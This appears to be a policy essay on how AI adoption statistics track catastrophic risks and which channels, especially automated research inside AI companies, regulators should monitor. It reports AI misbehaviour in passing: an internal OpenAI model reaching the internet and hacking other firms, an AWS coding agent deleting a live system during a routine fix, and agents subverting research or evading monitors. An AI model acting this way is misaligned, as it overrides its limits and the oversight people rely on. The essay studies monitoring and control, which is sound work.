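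If a threat needs AI to run robots, laboratories and factories, the slow growth in the number of robots gives some warning. Companies shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and Counterpoint Research forecasts more than 50,000 for 2026, which would bring the two-year total to roughly 60,000. Lee says replacing people would take 100 million to a billion robots. Reaching 100 million would take between 10 and 11 years if the stock doubled annually, or just under seven if it tripled. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years after someone builds the first robot with all the necessary abilities, and he doesn't think anyone is close to building it.

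The useful part of the warning could be much shorter. If the stock doubled every year, it would reach 1% of its final number between six and seven years before the end of that growth, and 10% a little over three years before. Governments might see little reason to act until then. Forecasts could also lag behind actual sales. In June, Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of around 28,000 humanoids in China in 2026. Chinese customers bought about 78% of the world's humanoids in the first half of the year, and if that share held, sales in China passed 28,000 by the end of September.

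A secret build-up of robots and factories would be hard to hide at full scale. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that they would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. But Cotra considers a route that counting robots would not detect, in which superintelligent AI directs people and laboratory robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop, even with very capable AI.

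## Do adoption statistics follow the dangerous uses?

Robot counts give some warning of threats that need AI to act in the physical world. The best-known statistics on AI adoption count businesses, workers or chatbot users instead. Several of the most dangerous uses could grow enormously without changing these figures, even when the figures are accurate.

### Surveys of businesses

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% of US businesses use AI, according to the latest figure from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau samples 1.2 million businesses with employees and contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks. It asks whether the business has used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. A bakery that asked a chatbot for a slogan and a bank whose agents approve loans would both answer yes. The figure mostly describes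 firm workflows, but it also includes labor substitution, and the question doesn't separate the two.

Changes in the wording of the U.S. Census Bureau's question have affected measured AI adoption. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. When the bureau broadened the question, measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. A chart that joined the two series would show a false boom in adoption. Since October 19, 2026, the bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, with a note that this used to be called AI. It is unclear whether the new name affects the answers.

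The result also depends on which firms answer and how much each one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a longer version of the survey from the winter of 2025–26, to which only about 10% of businesses responded. It found that about 18% of firms used AI, but weighting firms by number of employees raised the share to 32%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported a much higher figure, 69%, based on responses from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Those executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity.

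The consulting firm McKinsey also asks companies about profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had had any effect on their operating profit. This is a better sign of real change than whether a company uses AI, but the effect on profit can easily differ from the danger. A hospital might let AI choose drug doses without saving any money, and a shop might earn more from AI-written advertisements that endanger nobody.

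### Workers and chatbot users

Surveys of workers give higher figures than the Census Bureau's. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees polled by Gallup said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Another study involving Gallup found that 28% used it at least weekly (Chalfant 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

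Surveys of workers and businesses can give different AI adoption rates and both be accurate. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, compared with 41% of workers. Large firms are more likely to use AI, and they employ more people. Some employees also use chatbots for work even though their employer has never adopted one.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating such figures as evidence of diffusion, because someone who has used AI once may not have changed how they work. Data on working hours support their objection. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. If users and non-users work the same hours, the average user spends about 14% of working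 time with AI, or about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

Chatbot companies measure adoption by counting users. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its September 2026 *DevDay 2026 Recap*. In October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The totals aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals.

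These user totals mostly describe consumer chat, though many people also use popular chatbots at work. On weekdays, only about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat app and Cowork, its tool for office tasks, are personal. They are therefore a poor measure of how much of people's private lives involves AI, and they don't show what people asked for.

### Assistance or delegation?

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to distinguishing firm workflows from labor substitution. It analyzes individual conversations, and Claude rates how much the user took part in each one. In "automation", the user hands Claude a task and may make a few corrections. In "augmentation", the user learns something, checks work or develops it with Claude.

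Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified 52% of conversations on the Claude.ai chat site in November 2025 as assistance and 45% as automation. PPC Land reported that assistance had reached 53% by February 2026. Automation includes full delegation, where the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with little further discussion. Full delegation rose from 27% of conversations in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November.

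People seem to have become slightly less willing to hand work over, but the chat site is a misleading measure of this because delegated work has been moving elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) found in its March 2026 edition that coding tasks were moving from chat to more automated tools. Suppose people delegate the whole task in 45 of 100 conversations on a chat site. If 20 of those tasks move to a coding agent, 25 of the remaining 80 conversations are delegated, or 31%. The delegated share on the site has fallen by almost a third, although people delegate as much as before.

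Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate much more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automation. That share fell sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. Coding agents split a job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so the same work can look quite different in the data.

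In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. About two thirds of the difference in autonomy between these products came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and one third came from different kinds of task.

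Delegating a task to AI doesn't necessarily replace a worker. A translator who has Claude write a first draft may keep the job, and many people delegate tasks they would never have paid someone to do. But the split between delegation and other uses is a much better indicator of effects on jobs than the total number of users, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment fell in the occupations where people mainly delegated tasks.

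### When a company has already answered yes

Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% to 26%. If the Census Bureau had asked the company in both months whether it used AI, the answer would have been yes each time, so the change would have added nothing to the national adoption figure. Weighting the survey by employment would not have helped, because the company's yes would have counted for all its employees both times.

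A more detailed questionnaire would have the same weakness. The longer version of the survey covers 15 business functions, including research and development, but an AI company could have ticked that box long before its agents led any projects.

AI companies would barely affect the survey's results even if they were new to AI. If five leading developers all changed their answer from no to yes at once, the share of the sample's 1.2 million businesses answering yes would rise by about 0.0004 percentage points.

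At Anthropic, the change was in how much each employee used AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A company could go from asking AI for occasional advice to using it this much without changing its answer to the Census Bureau.

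### Comparing the growth rates

AI use seems to have grown much faster in 2026 inside the leading AI companies than among businesses in general. The second-quarter figures come from TechInformed's description of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper based on the Census survey. The figures on near-daily use come from polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, as described in Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. The rows on Anthropic and OpenAI use the companies' own measures.

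| What grew in 2026 | Earlier value | Later value | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US businesses using AI | Just over 21% (second quarter) | 25.0% (latest, reported in December) | About 1.2 times |
| Share of businesses with 250 or more employees using AI | About 30% (February) | About 40% (October) | About 1.3 times |
| Share of US adults using AI at least six days a week | 8% (March) | 19% (August) | About 2.4 times |
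| Agent-workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research | Under 1 (May) | 5.7 (November) | More than 5 times |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | More than 26 times |

The growth multiples in the table aren't directly comparable, so they don't prove that AI is spreading twenty times faster inside Anthropic than elsewhere. The share of businesses using AI can at most quadruple from its current level, because it can't exceed 100%, while OpenAI's ratio has no upper limit. The same increase also gives a larger multiple when the starting value is small. Near-daily use and use by large businesses both grew by about ten percentage points, but near-daily use more than doubled because it started at 8%.

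The more serious problem is that the business figures measure how many firms use AI at all, while the AI company figures measure how intensively one firm uses it. Part of the apparent gap between AI companies and other firms therefore comes from comparing different measures. Ordinary firms may also be using AI much more intensively than before. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

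Even the AI companies' own figures can't be used to rank them. In August, Anthropic reported six agent hours for each employee hour and OpenAI about three, but Anthropic counted interactive agents across the company while OpenAI counted agents in its research organization. A fair comparison would require the same measure everywhere, such as the share of research tasks that agents lead at AI companies, drug makers and chip designers.

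A weaker conclusion holds despite all these problems. The Census, Gallup and user figures for the rest of the year could have been almost identical if AI's role in Anthropic's research had stayed at its February level.

### Revenue, tokens and computing capacity

Measures of volume avoid some of the problems with yes-or-no surveys because they rise when existing users do more. Revenue is the easiest of these to understand. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, writes that OpenAI earns money from advertising, subscriptions and usage fees, and that its products reach 2.5 million businesses.

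Revenue also depends on price. If a company halves its price and customers use 60% more, revenue falls by 20%. Free users bring in only advertising money, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing. A developer's own research agents earn no revenue until they lead to something the company can sell. Investment has a different weakness, because it measures what companies expect. Lichtenberg reports that global capital spending related to AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, much of it for data centers that will be used later.

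Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so counting them shows how much work models process. More valuable work tends to use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. In Anthropic's data, conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about one twentieth as many tokens.

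Token counts are an especially poor measure of danger. A correct answer about a pathogen might use a few hundred tokens, while an agent that spends all night failing to fix a harmless bug might use millions. A better model can even use fewer tokens because, as Friar points out, it may finish a task in fewer attempts.

Computing capacity is the only one of these three measures that covers a developer's private work as well as its sales. Its weakness is that the same capacity can do more work as software and hardware improve. Friar reports that software changes raised OpenAI's efficiency at generating tokens by more than 15%. In tests, the company's first custom chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as commercial systems. A data center could therefore do far more work next year with the same electricity.

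Total capacity also doesn't show how the chips are used. Suppose a developer uses 80% of its chips to serve customers and 20% for research. If it switches to 60% and 40%, its research computing doubles while its total capacity stays the same. For this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how AI companies divide their computing power. The paper warns that no measure of automated research is reliable on its own.

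### Which threats do the figures follow?

A statistic leads a threat if it rises before the danger does, and lags if it rises afterward. It misleads if a reasonable person would often draw the wrong conclusion from it.

| Threat | What matters most | Value of the usual adoption figures |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover that begins inside an AI company | How much research AI does there, and how well people check it | None, and misleading if slow business adoption seems reassuring |
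| Loss of control through ordinary firms | How many firms depend on AI they can't check or replace | Leading, but imprecise |
| Biological attack | How many people could get dangerous help | Misleading |
| Large cyberattack | Who has a capable model, and how exposed the victims are | None for attackers, some for victims |
| Coup | Which military and government jobs AI does, and whom it obeys | None |
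| Gradual disempowerment | How much work AI could do without people | Misleading for simple use, leading for delegation, lagging for jobs |
| Disempowerment through culture, or accumulating harms | How far people rely on AI for beliefs and decisions | Leading, but only for reach |
| Threats that need robots | How many capable machines AI could direct | None, and robot counts are better |

User totals are a poor guide to the risk of biological attacks because they may not change on the day a company releases the weights of a more dangerous model. The Census survey is no help with coups because it covers businesses and leaves out armies and government agencies.

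The figures are most useful for judging how far society relies on AI. Christiano's slow failures require AI to be so widespread that people can no longer correct it or do without it. If three quarters of US businesses don't use AI, that point is still some way off. Bonney and colleagues also found that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer functions. But among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, half or more already used AI last winter, and the failure of a few large banks could do more harm than the failure of thousands of shops.

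The Census survey also gives some advance notice of adoption. Lichtenberg reports that 28.2% of businesses expect to use AI within six months, and such forecasts have recently been close. According to TechInformed, over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But using AI is different from depending on it. To measure dependence, the bureau would have to ask how long a business could keep working if its AI stopped.

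How often people use chatbots is a more useful measure than how many have tried them. Near-daily use more than doubled in about five months, which suggests that chatbots are becoming part of ordinary routines. But the increase doesn't show whether people are asking for recipes or letting a chatbot decide whom to trust.

Asking what AI does at a firm is a better way to track labor substitution than asking whether the firm uses it. In the winter survey, 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to assist with tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. After accounting for those two factors, the paper found no clear link between job cuts and the number of tasks workers used AI for. The number of functions in which firms use AI might therefore give earlier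 warning of substitution than the number of users.

Direct questions about jobs can miss substitution that has already happened. Tabarrok reports that 2.0% of businesses said AI had reduced their total employment in the last six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change. A firm with 100 employees that would have hired five more people if not for AI could truthfully report no change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) suggests this is common. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

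Counts of layoffs are even less reliable, because they depend on the reason an employer chooses to give. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, US employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. The rate at which AI replaced workers is very unlikely to have fallen thirtyfold in five months.

Adoption figures also help show how exposed infrastructure is if they separate industries and functions. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses were least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing, and most likely to use it in sales and marketing. An attacker who hijacked AI systems at random would therefore reach more marketing departments than production lines. But one utility whose AI controls pumps matters more than a thousand firms whose AI writes marketing copy. The survey leaves out local governments, which own many American water systems.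 It also doesn't record which model each business uses, so it can't show whether one flaw would affect ten power companies or only one.

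## Which channels should be monitored most closely, and what should be measured?

Public adoption figures miss many of the uses of AI that a catastrophe could depend on, so governments and researchers need other measurements. Automated research inside AI companies deserves the most extra monitoring, because the worst outcomes could start there and outsiders see very little of it. Consumer chat deserves the least, although it has by far the most users.

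### Five criteria

A channel deserves closer monitoring if severe threats depend heavily on it. Monitoring a channel that a threat requires can show whether the threat is possible at all, while monitoring one that amplifies the threat shows only whether its likelihood has changed. Monitoring is also more useful for channels that outsiders can currently see little of.

Warning time is harder to weigh. A danger that develops within months needs closer watching than one that takes decades, because people have less time to respond if they discover it late. But if a danger could develop within a week, a quarterly report would usually come too late, and only continuous monitoring would help.

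The last criterion is the burden of monitoring, which includes expense, lost privacy and exposed business secrets. This burden grows with the number of people or organizations monitored.

The table ranks the five channels by these criteria. The ranking is our own judgment, and someone who weighs the criteria differently could reasonably choose another order.

| Rank and channel | Worst threats that use it | Dependence | What outsiders see now | Warning time | Cost of closer monitoring |
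|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated research | AI takeover | Required for the short route through one company | Very little | Perhaps months | Few companies, but valuable secrets |
| 2. Physical production | Coup with a robot army, extinction that AI survives | Required | Civilian robots fairly well, military ones poorly | Years for mass production, less for an army | Moderate, but includes military secrets |
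| 3. Labor substitution | Gradual disempowerment, coup | Required | Hiring fairly well, government posts poorly | Probably years | Low where payroll records exist |
| 4. Firm workflows | Loss of control through ordinary firms | Required for some versions | Whether firms use AI, but not how far they depend on it | Years to build up, though failures could be sudden | Moderate, because there are so many firms |
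| 5. Consumer chat | Biological attack, loss of influence over culture | Mostly amplifying | User totals, but not what people ask | Short for an attack, long for culture | Very high loss of privacy |

Some parts of a channel need closer monitoring than the channel's rank suggests. Soldiers, police officers and senior officials hold a small share of all jobs, but replacing people who could refuse an illegal order with AI is far more dangerous than replacing the same number of translators. A government that can study only a few occupations should start with these.

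Biological and cyber attacks fit the ranking poorly because they depend more on who can get a capable model than on the channel. Monitoring for them should therefore track how people get access to such models, especially through open-weight releases and stolen weights.

### How the ranking changes with one's view of AI

Someone convinced by the takeover argument would put automated research even further ahead and give little weight to hiring figures or total chatbot use. Their next priority would be the ways a dangerous system could reach the outside world, such as internet access, stolen weights and machines that a software update could redirect.

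Under Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly, firm workflows would be monitored most closely, since they expect the danger to come from how organizations deploy AI. Physical production would come second, because errors there can injure people directly. Automated research would come third rather than last, because they accept that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that watching a few companies is a precaution that takes little effort.

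Under the gradual disempowerment argument, labor substitution would rank first. Firm workflows would rank second, because staff who only approve AI's decisions may lose their influence before they lose their jobs. Physical production would matter because AI could replace manual workers there. Consumer chat would move up to fourth because of its effect on culture, and automated research would mainly determine how fast the other changes happened.

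### What the law makes visible

Laws on advanced AI concentrate on models that companies release. Kwon and Casper compared the rules as of January 2026 and found that two state laws deal with internal use most explicitly: California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December. Both define deployment as giving a third party access, but add separate duties for models that a company uses internally.

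Both laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and to send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, SB 53's release requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's law takes effect at the start of 2027.

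| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Yes, for models with some connection to New York | Probably, but lawyers dispute how far |
| Regular information for the regulator | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries | A high-level safety framework, with detailed model reports only for models on the market |
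| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A duty to report throughout the model's life |
| Who decides whether a change to a model matters? | The company | The company | The company |

Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. New York requires large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years. California has no register, so its officials must work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

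A quarterly report also suits a product with numbered versions better than a system that changes every day. Suppose a company retrains its research agent daily and each change makes it 1% better at some task. No single change looks important, but after 60 days the agent is about 80% better at that task. If the company's own rules treat each change as minor, the state learns nothing about the improvement until the next summary, which may omit the underlying test results.

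Most of this information never reaches the public. The California Legislature exempted the internal-use assessments and incident reports from public-records requests. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Kwon and Casper note that the protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who happened to find a problem might not qualify. RAISE has no equivalent protection.

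The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy think tank, says that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the 2026 incident in which an internal model reached the internet and hacked other companies.

Even the published frameworks leave unclear who is responsible for some important safety tasks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical AI company's safety arrangements based on public documents. It found no named person or office responsible for the quarterly summaries or for pausing an AI system. It found someone with authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but no one with authority to restrict it. Companies may have such people without disclosing them, but outsiders can't check.

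### Does European law apply inside a company?

The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't apply when a company uses AI to develop its next commercial model, because that is product development.

The rules for general-purpose models, as opposed to complete systems, refer only to placing a model on the market. An introductory passage in the Act partly closes this gap by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since a research agent needs tools and access to the company's computers, most useful internal models would probably count as on the market.

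Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, still described the question as open in May 2026. One provision he examines covers systems whose output is used in the EU. If that provision applied, a company could not avoid the Act just by keeping its research agents in California.

For models within the Act's scope, the voluntary Code of Practice is stronger than the state laws in one respect. It calls for new tests when a model gains tools or computing power, not only on fixed dates. But the company decides whether a change is important enough to require new tests, and it may never have to write the detailed report on the abilities of a model it doesn't release.

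### Changes since January 2026

California has gone furthest since then. Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that in September 2026 the state adopted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the auditors can judge whether a system exceeds minimum legal requirements.

Later that month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft further rules, reviving a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations would require independent testing during training and development as well as at release, let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and allow it to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's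 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, but the recommendations aren't law yet.

Congress has several bills on the subject. IFP reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential federal reports on the risks of internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on an internal model that showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research. This rule would fit the takeover threat better than one triggered by a model's release, because it depends on what the model can do inside the company.

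### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator who receives only a company's summaries can't tell whether they are accurate. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

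OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

Embedded evaluators can compare what a company reports with what its staff and agents do. Their main weakness is that the company still has some control over what the public learns. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed how much redactions can remove. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped midway.

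Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run. They work for Apollo, one of OpenAI's assessors, so they have an interest in more outside assessment. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because a company could narrow a voluntary arrangement just when the findings became embarrassing, and a legal right of access would make that harder.

### Measuring automated research and its oversight

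In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research. Many of them concern the "oversight gap", their term for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by making fewer mistakes and helping with the checking, and counting agents can't show which is happening.

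| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness | How sensitive the information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | Whether oversight would stop a disloyal agent | Doesn't show how often agents would try | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in major decisions, from staff surveys | Who really chooses training runs and releases | Staff may understate AI's role | High |
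| How researchers spend their working time | Whether they do research or mostly direct and review agents | Misses thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by type of review | Whether oversight keeps up with the work | Some defects appear only much later | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Successful concealment lowers the count | Moderate to high |
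| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the same work | Companies may keep hiring until automation is nearly complete | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading such measures together. A company's defect count, for example, can fall just because people review less code. Suppose agents produce 1,000 pieces of code a month, of which 100 contain a serious mistake. If people review half of the code and catch every mistake in it, they report 50 defects. If they later review only a tenth, they report ten. The defect count has fallen by 80%, but the code is no better and 90 mistakes now go undetected instead of 50.

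The paper also suggests listing what agents may do without human approval. The list is easier to compile than most of the other measures. It also indicates danger more directly than the number of agents does, because one agent that can launch a large training run may be more dangerous than a thousand that can only suggest code changes.

### What the last human reviewers catch

Pistillo and colleagues focus on reviewing work and making decisions, the parts of research that people still control. They propose planting flaws, such as a backdoor in code, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray displays. Outside researchers have tested AI companies' automated monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the companies' human reviewers.

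The test needs many planted flaws to be convincing. If reviewers catch all 30 flaws in a test, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%, because reviewers who miss 10% of flaws would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that they miss fewer than one flaw in 100 would take about 300 flaws and no misses. Reviewers may also be more careful if they know that a test is under way, so even a good score could overstate how well they usually do.

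Speed matters as well as accuracy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An agent that acts once every ten seconds could take about 1,000 actions in that time. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action until people have dealt with the problem. A sudden increase would warn a government that the reviewers were overwhelmed, perhaps while an incident was still going on.

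For decisions about research, they want automation levels for each kind of task instead of one company-wide percentage, because an average can hide a fully automated project. If AI leads a quarter of all tasks, it might lead a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects. The second case is more dangerous because no person leads any step in those projects. They also suggest reporting how much computing power agents can use for experiments of their own choosing.

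Companies would then list the decisions they will never leave to AI, such as approving a release or weakening the monitoring of agents. The list alone is little evidence that people make these decisions, because a person can sign whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore plant bad proposals and measure how often people reject them. They cite a trial in which each person's AI agent had secretly been told to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

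### Indicators for the other channels

For biological misuse, the most useful figures would be how many people can use a highly capable model without biology safeguards, and how often independent testers get dangerous help from models that have them. Governments could also test whether DNA suppliers stop suspicious orders. For cyberattacks, they could measure how long after the discovery of a serious flaw hospitals and water plants install the fix, and compare that with how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

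For labor substitution, statistical agencies could ask firms how much of their output they could produce for a month without staff, and how long they could operate without AI. The first answer would track workers' bargaining power and the second, firms' dependence on AI. Tax records would show whether the state still relies on people's work for revenue. In armies and police forces, a legislature could count the posts whose holders can refuse an order and track how many AI has taken over.

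For physical production, a count of robots should separate machines that can do varied work from those that repeat one movement. It should also include how many a single company or office could redirect with a software update, because a million robots split among 100 independent operators are harder to seize than 100,000 under one. Remote laboratories could report how they check their customers and how many orders they refuse.

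Outsiders can also collect some evidence on firms without waiting for new laws. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 traces that AI systems outside human control might leave, including purchasing records, leaked access keys and unexpected network connections. Experts interviewed for the paper had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models. Among behavioral signs, they considered strange output the most reliable, such as an agent doing far more than its task required. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent given a routine bug fix deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. There is no confirmed case of catastrophic loss of control to test these signs against, and agents running entirely on a user's own computers would leave fewer of them.

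### Leaked secrets and gamed figures

Reports on research automation could help competitors. How a company divides its computing power might reveal which method it considers promising, and a government database of such reports would attract spies. IFP thinks the problem is manageable, since leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand most general technical trends. It favors public disclosure, except for some details of new breakthroughs, but would require only risk-related disclosures.

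Chan and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive figures only to auditors or officials, or publishing industry averages. Averages give little confidentiality when they cover only a few companies. If there are only two, each can use its own figure to calculate the other's. Confidential reports avoid this, but the public then has to trust whoever reads them.

A company can also improve its figures without becoming safer. If regulators treat "AI leads" as a warning level, a manager could ask staff to approve a few extra steps so that the same work counts as "AI collaborates". Companies that choose their own tests can publish only the favorable results. Flaws planted by an outsider are harder to game because the staff don't know where they are. Comparing measures that should move together also helps. A report that AI's role has barely changed would look suspicious if the computing power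 used by agents had tripled.

### The danger of monitoring private chats

Watching consumer chat for attackers would mean searching the private conversations of more than a billion people, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day and ten of them involve a real plan for an attack. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in 10,000 would still produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, or about 11,000 for every real plan it caught.

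People might also stop asking about illness, sex or politics if they thought an official could read the answers. A leader planning a coup would find government access to everyone's chats very useful for identifying opponents, so access meant to reduce one catastrophic threat could increase another. It would also miss attackers who run an open-weight model at home.

Narrower methods are easier to defend. A provider can check for a few highly dangerous subjects and pass on only serious cases under clear legal rules. Researchers can study deceptive or manipulative AI through conversations that users choose to share. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of real incidents this way. Shared conversations aren't a representative sample, since people post the strange ones, but they can reveal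 problems nobody had thought to test for.

### When holding a model back makes things worse

Governments and companies often respond to a dangerous model by delaying its release. AI Futures Notes argues that delay can increase the risk of takeover and of extreme concentration of power if the company keeps using the model for its own research. The internal model may shape the aims of the successor it helps build, so the best opportunity to intervene may have passed by the time that successor is ready for the public.

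Delaying a model's release also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Suppose capabilities double every four months. If the company releases models two months after it starts using them, its internal models are about 1.4 times as capable as the public ones. With an eight-month delay, they are four times as capable. Outside researchers then study outdated models, politicians underestimate the technology, and the company's leaders gain an advantage that nobody can check.

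Public release also has downsides. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying the release of the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes people safer in the short term. Public models also help rivals automate their own research, which might be the strongest argument against releasing them. The article tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay release unless they also slow development and internal use.

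That conclusion is persuasive for general research ability but weaker for narrow dangers. Restricting Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders months to repair software, and safeguards on virology questions withhold little that the public needs to know about AI's progress. When limits on dangerous uses work, they are therefore better than withholding a whole model. If a model stays in-house, its developer should still publish what it can do. Laws that require the most detailed reports only on release encourage secrecy instead, because developers can report less by not releasing a model.

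### Moving resources out of risky research

IFP proposes a way to slow dangerous research without slowing everything else. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development, but their letter didn't define the word. Under IFP's proposal, the government and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and at what level. If a company exceeded that level, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work.

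Some of these resources would go to wider use of existing AI, such as serving more customers or building applications for medicine. The rest would go to making models safer or preparing society for attacks. A company that used 60% of its chips for automated research might cut that to 30%, moving 20% to serving customers and 10% to safety. Its data centers would stay busy, and new income would offset part of what it gave up.

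IFP doesn't argue that the risks justify such a shift today. It wants the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, to draft guidelines now so that officials don't have to invent them during a crisis. It also proposes giving the center at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside AI companies. This preparation would be useful even if research never accelerated, because the government also needs people who understand AI to deal with cyberattacks or biological risks.

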